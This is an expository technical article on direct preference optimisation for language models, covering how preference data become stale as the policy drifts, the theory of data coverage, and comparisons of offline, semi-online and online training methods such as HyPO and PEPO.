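# Direct preference optimisation with stale preference data

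## How preference training works and how its data become stale

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF uses the same kind of pairs to build a second model that scores answers, then has the language model write new answers for the second model to score. DPO skips both steps and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs.

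Developers usually collect the comparisons before training begins and don't change them until it ends. But the language model changes with every update, and the answers in the dataset often came from a different model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model in training eventually "generates text that looks nothing like the training pairs". The size of this mismatch depends on how long training runs and how closely the pairs resembled the model's output at the start. Preference data are stale when the answers in them, or the judgements about those answers, date from before the model reached its current state.

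### The RLHF loop

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For anything longer than a few words this product is tiny, so calculations use its natural logarithm. A log-probability of −45 means a probability of about 3 in 10²⁰. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for anything that assigns probabilities to actions.

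Preference training follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the standard procedure described by Rafailov and colleagues, the SFT model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and human labellers pick the better one. A prompt with its winning and losing answers is called a *preference pair*.

To turn choices into scores, RLHF borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$, and that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

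$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference in quality matters. Equally good answers split the votes evenly, and a lead of 1 wins about 73% of the time. The *reward model* is a network that estimates $r$. Developers often start it from the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to make the labellers' choices probable. With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, that means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ on average over the pairs.

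Reinforcement learning then repeats a cycle. The policy, which begins as a copy of the SFT model, writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from this score for drifting away from the *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The penalty is a constant, β, times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Suppose an answer scores 2.0 and has a log-probability of −42 under the policy and −45 under the reference model. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which leaves a net reward of 1.7. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with a better net reward than expected become more probable. The next cycle starts from the updated policy.

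The average of that log-ratio over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty helps keep the answers varied. Its second purpose bears on stale data. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reward model is accurate only around the kind of answer it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy near those answers.

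The cycle takes a lot of memory and time to run. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues note in *SLiC-HF* (2023) that PPO adds a reward network and a value network (which predicts the expected reward), each of which may be as large as the policy. They also note that generating answers inside the training loop slows every step.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

DPO aims at the same optimum without the cycle. Its derivation starts from the quantity that RLHF maximises, which for a prompt $x$ is the average reward minus the penalty:

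$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. If the policy could be any probability distribution at all, the best one would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

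The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. When β is 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies one answer's odds against another by about 2.7, and an advantage of 0.7 multiplies them by about 1,100.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the proof, which is brief. Divide the objective by β and write the KL divergence as an average log-ratio. The objective becomes the average, over the policy's answers, of

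$$\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

The numerator equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x)$, so the average is $\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the average is largest only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

As a recipe for computing the best policy this is useless, because $Z(x)$ sums over every answer the model could conceivably give. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

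$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is identical for both answers and cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences with no reward model in it and nothing incomputable. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, ask it to make the labellers' choices probable, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

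$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)] \big), \qquad \text{where } \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This is the reward model's loss with the reward replaced by a log-ratio. That log-ratio times β is the *implicit reward*, a score based on how much more or less likely DPO training has made the model to write an answer. The winner's log-ratio minus the loser's is the *implicit reward margin*. The match with RLHF holds at the ideal optimum and depends on coverage, the extent to which the dataset includes the answers a policy might give.

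In an example pair with β at 0.1, the winner has a log-probability of −42 under the policy and −45 under the reference model, so its log-ratio is 3. The loser has −50 under the policy and −46 under the reference model, so its log-ratio is −4. The margin is therefore 7, or 0.7 after multiplication by β. Since σ(0.7) is about 0.67, the implied probability that a labeller would choose the winner is about 67%, and the loss is −log 0.67, about 0.40. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and every loss is log 2, about 0.69.

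Papers report both kinds of margin, sometimes under the same name. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) leaves β out and would record this pair as 7, while *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) includes it and would record 0.7. Thresholds from different papers can't be compared without knowing which convention each paper uses.

DPO is one of several direct alignment algorithms, which update the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that the best-known ones apply different loss functions to the same margin, and that each is a standard loss for binary classification. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses a squared loss and SLiC-HF a hinge loss. The losses compare as follows, where $m$ is the margin before multiplication by β.

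| Method | Loss for one pair | Loss for the worked pair | Margin at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1 + e^{-\beta m})$ | 0.40 | never |
| IPO | $(m - 1/(2\beta))^2$ | 4 | 5 |
| SLiC-HF, reference-model form | $\max(0,\ 1 - \beta m)$ | 0.3 | 10 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO because the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If one answer always beats another in the data, DPO pushes the loser's probability towards zero however large β is. IPO gives every pair the same target margin. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) expresses this target as a scaled margin of one half, so IPO would pull the worked pair's margin back from 7 to 5. The table shows the hinge loss as later papers use it. The original loss of Zhao and colleagues had no reference model. It compared the two raw log-probabilities, penalised any gap below 1 in their experiments, and added a term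 that kept the policy close to its SFT training. The reference model already separates the worked pair by exactly 1, so a policy starting from that model would have learned nothing from the comparison.

### Answers the policy would no longer write

These losses contain no term for where the answers came from. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, consider this an advantage of DPO because it can train on any labelled pair. The mismatch appears when training ends, because the policy has learned from the reference model's answers but must then produce its own (*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, 2025).

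Preference data can fail to match the policy in three ways. The answers may come from a different model, or from an earlier version of the same model. The third possibility is that the labels, or a reward model built from them, are based on answers unlike the ones the policy now gives. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the first two by when they arise. The dataset's answers can differ from the policy's before the first update, and a further mismatch develops as training changes the policy.

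Models are often trained on preferences between answers that other models wrote, because human labels cost money and public datasets are free. Zhao and colleagues trained their summarisation model on 64,000 human judgements of other models' summaries. They presented this as a saving, and the trained model did improve, but they noted that those summaries might differ greatly from their own model's. When they trained directly on these pairs, the loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer and never settled at a stable length. This did not happen with pairs sampled from their own SFT model. They hypothesised that the other models' summaries were the cause.

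Guo and colleagues tried to measure the gap. They used GPT-2 Large, an early and small language model, as the policy, with preference pairs built from its own answers, and had PaLM 2 S, a later Google model, answer the same prompts. GPT-2 Large gave the PaLM answers clearly lower log-probabilities than its own answers, whether preferred or rejected. That direction is expected, but the size of the difference is harder to interpret because a log-probability falls with every extra token and the comparison does not include the answers' lengths. The two models also differ more than most pairs a developer would choose.

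Rafailov and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested a partial remedy. If the model that wrote the pairs is available, it can serve as both the reference model and the starting point for training. If not, they suggested first fine-tuning a model on the winning answers so that it resembles the source of the data. Either step narrows the initial gap between the policy and that source, but as Guo and colleagues point out, neither addresses how the policy changes during training.

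In the worked pair, the winner was about 2.7 times as likely as the loser under the reference model. The model could plausibly have given either answer, so a label telling them apart was informative. Under the trained policy, the winner is about 3,000 times as likely. The pair's loss is still 0.40, so it still affects training, but it now steers the policy away from an answer it almost never gives and doesn't cover any mistakes the policy makes instead.

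Researchers call an answer *on-policy* if it was sampled from the current policy and *off-policy* if it came from anything else, including an earlier version of the policy. Pairs sampled from the SFT model are therefore on-policy for the first update of a DPO run and off-policy for every later update.

### Offline, semi-online and online training

The obvious way to deal with old answers is to generate new ones, and the practical choice is how often. Lanchantin and colleagues set this with a single number, the refresh interval *s*. Their system keeps two copies of the model, one that is trained and one that generates the training answers. After every *s* updates, the system copies the trained copy's parameters into the generator. If *s* is infinite, the generator never changes and training is *offline*. If *s* is 1, every update uses answers from the latest policy and training is *online*.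 Anything between is *semi-online*, and they tried intervals of 5, 10 and 100. At an interval of 100, an answer comes from a policy at most 99 updates old.

Iterative DPO, an older practice, is close to offline training. The developer trains on the whole dataset, has the resulting model generate a new set of answers, and trains again.

In online DPO, the current policy writes several answers to a prompt at each update. A reward model scores them, and the policy is trained with the ordinary DPO loss, using the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. Guo and colleagues instead use two answers and ask a large language model which is better, presenting them in both orders and averaging the results because such judges tend to favour answers in a particular position. The same procedure works for IPO and SLiC-HF. *Understanding the performance gap between online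 and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline versions of IPO that share a loss function and differ only in where the answers come from, so the online version's advantage can be attributed to that difference.

The term *offline* covers different kinds of data in these experiments. In those of Lanchantin and colleagues, the offline answers come from the model that training starts from, so they become stale only because the policy changes during training. In those of Guo and colleagues, the offline pairs come from existing public datasets of human preferences, so the answers already differ from the policy's own when training starts, and the mismatch grows as the policy changes. A large gap between online and offline results in the second setting could come partly from the initial mismatch, from the later change in the policy, or from the judges,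 since humans labelled the offline pairs and a language model labelled the online ones.

RLHF is online in this scheme, except that PPO often makes several updates on one batch of answers before the policy writes more, so some answers are a few updates old when PPO uses them. PPO allows for this by weighting each token according to how much its probability has changed since the policy wrote it, and by capping that weight. Lanchantin and colleagues report that developers usually make no more than several updates per batch. RLHF therefore uses no answers from other models, and only recent ones from its own policy.

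Generating fresh answers takes computing time. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 graphics processors for training and at least 8 more to generate answers. A longer interval between updates makes the work easier to organise, because the processors generating answers can produce many in parallel without waiting for the next update. New answers also need new judgements, and human labellers cannot keep pace with a training run. A commercial language model can, but its judgements cost money. Ko and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's judgements in one method, Direct Nash Optimization, at $34,000.

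### Judgements based on earlier answers

A reward model is cheaper, but it brings back a form of staleness that fresh answers do not fix. It was trained on pairs from an earlier model, usually the SFT model, so later in the run it has to score answers unlike any it has seen. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) describes such training as online with respect to the policy but not with respect to preferences, and gives answer length as an example. Labellers may have compared answers of a certain length, while the policy has since learned to write longer ones. The labels do not show which of two long answers is better, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Ordinary RLHF and online DPO with a fixed reward model both have this weakness in full.

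As a model's answers change, old preference labels become less relevant to them, though the labels may still be correct. If people preferred one summary to another last year and still want the same things from a summary, the first is still better. Changes in what people want are a separate problem, which Jian and Yang model while holding the answer pairs fixed.

An ageing reward model can be replaced with a judge that never trained on the old pairs. Guo and colleagues use a large language model, which judges each new pair from written instructions. This keeps the judgements up to date but introduces a different source of error. On the three datasets they tested, their judge, PaLM 2 L, agreed with human labellers between 69% and 73% of the time.

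Singhal and colleagues instead keep the reward model and update it during training. The policy continually generates pairs of answers, and the reward model labels them for DPO. At intervals, a trusted source (people, or a strong language model in their place) labels a small selection of recent pairs, so the trusted labels cover answers the policy is giving now. In most of their tests, they selected the pairs whose two answers had the closest reward model scores. The trusted labels are used to train both the reward model and the policy. In the synthetic tasks, they started with 1,600 trusted labels and added between 1,000 and 4,000 during training, while the reward model supplied between 16,000 and 64,000.

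## What theory says about answers missing from the data

DPO training changes the policy's parameters in small steps, each taken against the gradient of the loss. For one preference pair the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser. A step against this gradient makes the winner more probable relative to the loser, although both probabilities can fall. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the step. It equals the chance, according to the implicit rewards, that a labeller would pick the loser, so a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin counts for little. In the worked pair, whose margin is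 0.7 after multiplication by β, the weight is σ(−0.7), or about 0.33.

At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so every pair has a weight of one half, regardless of how closely its answers resemble the model's own writing.

### Winners the reference model would hardly produce

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a conflicting claim in *P²-DPO*. They train models that answer questions about images, using pairs the model generates itself, partly because, they argue, DPO's gradient vanishes on winners from elsewhere. In their account, if the reference model gives the winner a probability close to zero, the ratio inside the implicit reward has a denominator close to zero, so the implicit reward goes to infinity and the pair's weight in the gradient goes to zero.

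The argument holds only if the policy's probability for the winner stays fixed while the reference model's shrinks. In DPO, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the two probabilities start out equal. If the winner has a log-probability of −400 under the reference model, it also has −400 under the policy, so the log-ratio is 0 and the weight is one half. The bracketed part of the gradient doesn't vanish either. A language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 minus its probability, which is largest for unlikely tokens.

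DPO can nearly stop learning from a pair long before the winner becomes a likely answer. With β at 0.1, the pair's gradient weight drops to 0.01 once the margin, before multiplication by β, reaches 46. If all of that margin came from the winner, a log-probability that started at −400 would have risen to −354, and in practice the policy would still never write that answer. The pair would then have changed what the policy writes only through the update's effect on other answers.

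*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives how a single update changes each answer's probability in a simplified model. An answer becomes more probable if it wins more of its comparisons than the implicit rewards predict, and less probable if it wins fewer. An answer that never appears in the data gets no update of its own. In a real network, the probabilities of some missing answers change anyway because all answers share parameters. In the paper's test of one training step on one pair, an answer similar in meaning to the winner also became more probable, while the probabilities of unrelated answers barely changed.

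### Three answers and one comparison

A small example shows what the loss leaves open. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The dataset contains a single kind of pair, in which A beats B. Two policies that training might produce are:

| | A | B | C | DPO loss on "A beats B" (β = 0.1) | KL divergence from the reference model |
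|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A-leaning policy | 0.59 | 0.0059 | 0.4041 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| C-leaning policy | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.9798 | 0.49 | 0.82 |

Both policies make A 100 times as likely as B. The reference model makes them equally likely, so the margin is log 100, about 4.6, for both policies, and everything DPO computes from the margin is also the same. Yet the C-leaning policy answers C 98% of the time, even though nobody has ever judged C. Kim, Bai and colleagues proved the general version. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, so does any policy made by multiplying its probabilities for all the answers in the data by a common factor and spreading the remaining probability over the absent answers in any way.

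The loss therefore doesn't determine which policy training arrives at. If each answer had its own independent score, gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. By the time A was 100 times as likely as B, the probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.009 and 0.12, which is better than either policy in the table if A is the best answer. A network with shared parameters might also push C's score up or down, and training on the pair "A beats B" wouldn't correct that.

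Sampling from the policy would reveal the difference. If the C-leaning policy writes two answers to the prompt, both are C about 96% of the time, which shows a developer that the policy has moved to an answer the dataset doesn't contain. About 4% of the time, the two answers are A and C, and a judge can compare them. The old data are consistent with either preference, but the judge's choice breaks the tie between the policies. If the judge prefers A, the DPO loss on the new pair is 0.66 for the A-leaning policy and 0.89 for the C-leaning one. If the judge prefers C, the losses are 0.73 and 0.53, so the C-leaning policy is better.

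### Global and partial coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this weakness into a theorem about how much of the space of answers a dataset must include. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with a bounded true reward, and that the reference model wrote both answers in every pair. They define *global coverage* as the existence of a constant $C$ such that

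$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{, prompt } x \text{ and answer } y.$$

"Every policy" includes one that always gives the reference model's least likely answer, so $C$ must be at least 1 divided by that answer's probability under the reference model. *Partial coverage* requires the same inequality only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Its constant can be far smaller because it excludes policies that training should never reach.

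Both guarantees assume that the learned reward (for DPO, the implicit reward) has an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's answers. Policies are compared by their true reward minus the KL penalty. Under global coverage with constant $C$, the DPO policy falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. RLHF has a bound of the same form with the smaller partial coverage constant, provided its reward model's scores never exceed some limit $R'$.

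Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. In a counterexample by Song and colleagues, the reference model gives only two of three possible answers. Suppose the implicit reward is 0.01 too low on both of those. With β at 0.1, each then has only 90.5% of its ideal probability, and the remaining 9.5% must go to the third answer. The reference model gives that answer a probability of zero, so the KL divergence is infinite and so is the shortfall, although the reward was almost exactly right on the answers in the data. Song and colleagues proved the same for IPO and conjectured it for other offline methods that learn by contrasting two answers.

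RLHF avoids this problem because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own fresh answers. As soon as the policy began to write the third answer, the penalty would outweigh any bounded reward. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence of an RLHF policy can't exceed $2R'/\beta$. This limit is loose, since with $R'$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1 it is 20, far above the KL divergence of either policy in the table. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a modest KL divergence can still have an enormous probability ratio for a particular answer, so they have to assume that the partial-coverage constant is reasonably small.

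Real language models technically meet the global condition because they give every token some probability, but the constant $C$ is then too large for the guarantee to be useful. An answer with a log-probability of −45 forces $C$ above 10¹⁹, and no achievable error is small enough to give a meaningful bound with a constant that large. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that the counterexample shows a bad policy to be consistent with an accurate implicit reward, but that it is unclear whether DPO would ever produce that policy.

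Treating each answer separately also overstates the requirement. Song and colleagues analysed a second setting, in which an answer's reward depends on a limited number of features that different answers share. A dataset can then omit the best answer and still contain enough variety to show which features matter. They proved that in such a case DPO can raise the probability of the missing best answer while lowering the probability of every answer in the data. An old dataset can therefore remain useful for training a policy that no longer produces similar answers, if the qualities that distinguished the preferred answers in the dataset still distinguish good answers from bad ones.

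### Adding fresh answers without labels

The contrast between the two guarantees led Song and colleagues to propose a hybrid method, HyPO. At each update, HyPO computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of old preference pairs. It also samples new answers from the current policy, which it uses only to estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The update lowers a weighted sum of the DPO loss and the KL divergence. HyPO needs no reward model or new labels, but it must generate text during training.

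In the three-answer example, HyPO would select the A-leaning policy, because the two policies have equal DPO losses and the A-leaning one has the lower KL divergence (0.38 against 0.82). It would do so even if C were the best answer. HyPO uses fresh unlabelled answers to estimate how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and it penalises that distance whether or not the answers have improved.

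Song and colleagues tested HyPO on a summarisation task with two models from Pythia, a family of open research models. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons and DPO won 44.4%, and the KL divergence was 49 for HyPO and 69 for DPO. The smaller model showed a similar pattern. On general chat, they used Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scored an average of 8.10 before this training on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model grades out of 10. The score was 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. HyPO still did worse at summarisation than published results for PPO, and Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory doesn't explain every benefit of online RLHF. A reward model might, for example, generalise better.

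### How coverage changes during training

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the reference model. If the policy keeps generating the training answers, coverage changes as the policy changes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied this change in a form of iterative DPO that fits each round's policy only to a fresh batch of labelled pairs from the previous round's policy.

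The *coverage improvement principle* is that each round of data collection and training makes the next one more informative. The first batch comes from the reference model and may contain few of the answers that the ideal policy would give. If the batch is large enough, training on it still moves the policy some way towards the ideal. The new policy gives those answers more often, so the second batch contains more comparisons between them, and training on it reduces the error further.

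Poor coverage increases the number of pairs an offline learner needs at every level of accuracy. To reduce the error in the policy's parameters to ε, the learner needs in the worst case on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, where $C$ now measures how well the initial policy's answers vary along the features that matter. On-policy DPO needs batches of about $C$ or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, whichever is larger, where $R$ is the limit on how far the ideal policy can be from the initial one. The number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of $R/\varepsilon$. If $C$ is 10,000, $R$ is 10 and ε is 0.1, then, ignoring constant factors, the offline learner needs about a million pairs, while on-policy DPO needs about five rounds of 10,000.

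The first batch must still exceed a threshold size for the theorem to give any guarantee, and both approaches need roughly $C$ pairs before they learn much. Kim, Yun and colleagues suggest that, under a slightly stronger assumption, a developer can vary the size of later rounds, collecting many pairs early, when coverage is poor, fewer in the middle rounds, and many again at the end for precision.

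Well-chosen old data can also replace some of the fresh data. Kim, Yun and colleagues describe a dataset of answers chosen so that together they determine every feature about equally well. Training on an equal mix of these and fresh answers removes the dependence on coverage and brings the policy close to the ideal in two rounds. A developer could build this dataset before training starts, but would need to know the relevant features and solve an optimisation problem for every prompt, which nobody can do for open-ended text.

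In repeated DPO, it is common to use each round's policy as the reference model for the next. In theory, if every round reaches its optimum, this compounds the effect of the reward. Five rounds with β at 0.1 produce the same policy as one round with β at 0.02, and with enough rounds the policy gives only the highest-scoring answer. Keeping the original reference model in every round avoids this.

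The theorem assumes that the policy is a simple function of fixed, known features, that the ideal policy belongs to the same family, and that the judge's choices follow the true preference probabilities. A large language model learns its features during training, and nobody knows whether it can represent the ideal policy. The measured advantage of fresh data is correspondingly smaller than the theoretical one. Kim, Yun and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with a reward model as judge, and scored it on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. After correction for answer length, the model won 32.0% of comparisons before DPO, 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive rounds of on-policy DPO, and 41.3% after three passes over a fixed set of pairs. The fixed data therefore gave a better result than one round of fresh data, but a worse result than two or three rounds.

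### Caution when nobody knows where the data came from

When developers can't generate and label new answers, they can use a *pessimistic* offline method, which avoids favouring answers on which there is little data. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO had guarantees only if the developer knew, at least approximately, how likely the source of the data was to write each answer. Developers usually can't know this for public datasets. For example, the popular UltraFeedback dataset contains answers from several models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute.

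Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, removed this requirement. Overoptimisation means that true quality falls while the training objective keeps improving. Their criterion for avoiding it is that the policy should compete with any alternative the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. For one prompt and an alternative policy $\pi^*$, the relevant constant is

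$$C^* = \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y)$ is the share of answer $y$ in the data. In the three-answer example A and B each make up half of the data, so for a policy that always answers A the constant is 1/0.5 = 2. For one that always answers C it is infinite. A guarantee for ordinary DPO depends on the worst constant of any policy, which here is infinite. Barla and colleagues' guarantee uses the constant of the policy in the comparison, so it promises a result nearly as good as always answering A. It promises nothing about C, which might be better.

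PEPO splits the preference pairs into a few parts and trains one DPO-style policy on each, with a small adjustment that makes each policy more conservative about its margins. To answer a prompt, PEPO puts the policies on a common scale and gives each candidate answer the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. An answer with a high probability under one policy therefore becomes unlikely if another policy's data gave no support for it. PEPO draws exactly from this combined distribution by sampling an answer from one policy and accepting or rejecting it, which takes longer the more the policies disagree.

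The proof covers only a tabular policy, one with a separate adjustable probability for every answer. The number of pairs it requires grows with the square of the number of possible answers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token answers, so the bound has no practical meaning for a language model. The policies are also not guaranteed to disagree where they should. They start from the same model, so if it generalises badly to an unseen answer, they may all make the same mistake.

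Barla and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback and measured how often the trained models beat the initial ones on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes over the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off, as they had hoped. The DPO version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs was not the best one. At each method's best point, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with Llama 3 8B, and two earlier pessimistic methods won 70.7% and 69.7%. Most of these experiments used a faster, token-by-token approximation to which the proof doesn't apply. PEPO also produces several policies that have to be run together, so the result can't easily serve as the starting point for further training.

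### What fresh answers can add when the labels are old

Coverage accounts for policies that drift towards unjudged answers. It doesn't explain how fresh answers could help in ordinary RLHF, where a reward model trained on the old pairs labels them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) describe this puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which holds that processing data can't add information about their source. All the reward model's information about human preferences came from the old pairs, and the policy's new answers contain no human judgement. DPO trains on the original pairs, so it has at least as much information to work with.

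They also proved that RLHF and offline DPO have the same solutions, however poor the coverage, if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of reward functions and training finds the true optimum. This is compatible with the coverage theorem, which assumes that RLHF's reward is bounded and DPO's implicit reward is not. The equivalence theorem's conditions rule out that difference.

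In practice, the online route still did better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise, using the DPO loss for both routes. They started the reward model from the same SFT model as offline DPO and trained it on the same human preferences. For the online route, the reward model picked each new pair from 25 summaries generated by the policy. GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries. According to the revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, offline DPO with the 1.4-billion-parameter model won 49.7% of comparisons, a second pass over the data raised this to 52.2%, and online DPO from the SFT model won 56.1%. Online DPO that started from the offline DPO policy won 59.3% with no new human labels.

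Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make the optimisation easier. Online training still improved on offline DPO when all the pairs came from the SFT model, which counts against the idea that the gap arises because reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. They accept that failure to stay near the reference model contributes to the gap, as the coverage theorem suggests, but doubt that it is the whole cause, because adding a KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, doesn't fully match online methods. Tang and colleagues have also used experiments to question how much this kind of theory predicts.

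They favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A network needs fewer examples to learn a simple function, so a reward model can learn a good rule from a limited set of preferences. Offline DPO has to learn a whole policy from the same set, and many policies that fit the pairs don't correspond to any simple rule. RLHF searches only among policies that are optimal for the simple rule the reward model has learned. Fresh answers allow that rule to be applied to what the policy now writes, but they add no information about preferences beyond what the original data contained.

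This explanation predicts that the gap will close when judging is as hard as writing, and the revised version reports two tests of this. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, and online training raised offline DPO's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. But a dataset covers a much larger share of two-word answers than of long ones, so the coverage theory also predicts this small gain. The second, more telling test scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary's wording matches, in order, a reference summary that the model never sees. Knowing the score is therefore as hard as knowing the reference text. The answers had their usual length and came from the model itself, and online training did not improve on offline DPO (0.352 against 0.354).

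### When the models cannot fit the preferences

The equivalence theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy are both expressive enough. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analysed what happens when this assumption fails. They assume unlimited data, perfect optimisation and, for the offline methods, response pairs sampled from the reference model. Quality is again true reward minus the KL penalty.

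| | The reward model can represent the true reward | The reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy can represent the ideal policy** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| **The policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and online DPO may not close the gap | Either can win. If both models are equally expressive, RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |

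With an accurate reward model and a limited policy, RLHF optimises the right quantity and finds the best policy available. DPO uses the policy's limited capacity to fit preferences between the answers in the data, which isn't the same as writing the best answers. With a poor reward model and a capable policy, RLHF optimises the wrong quantity. When the reward model and the policy are both limited, fresh answers can help online DPO. An imperfect model has to be wrong somewhere, and training on its own current answers moves the errors to answers it rarely gives.

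DPO has a further disadvantage when data are limited. Suppose the true reward depends on only 10 of 1,000 features. A reward model can exploit this, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 10 × log 1,000, or about 69, divided by the number of pairs. A policy's choice of first token must account for everything that might follow, which mixes the simple reward with the reference model's probabilities until all 1,000 features matter. Its error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1,000 divided by the number of pairs. Shi and colleagues proved this for two-token answers. The faster rate requires an estimator that searches for the right combination of features, which is generally impractical at scale. Their guarantee for a practical estimator is no better than DPO's in the range where they proved DPO's limit.

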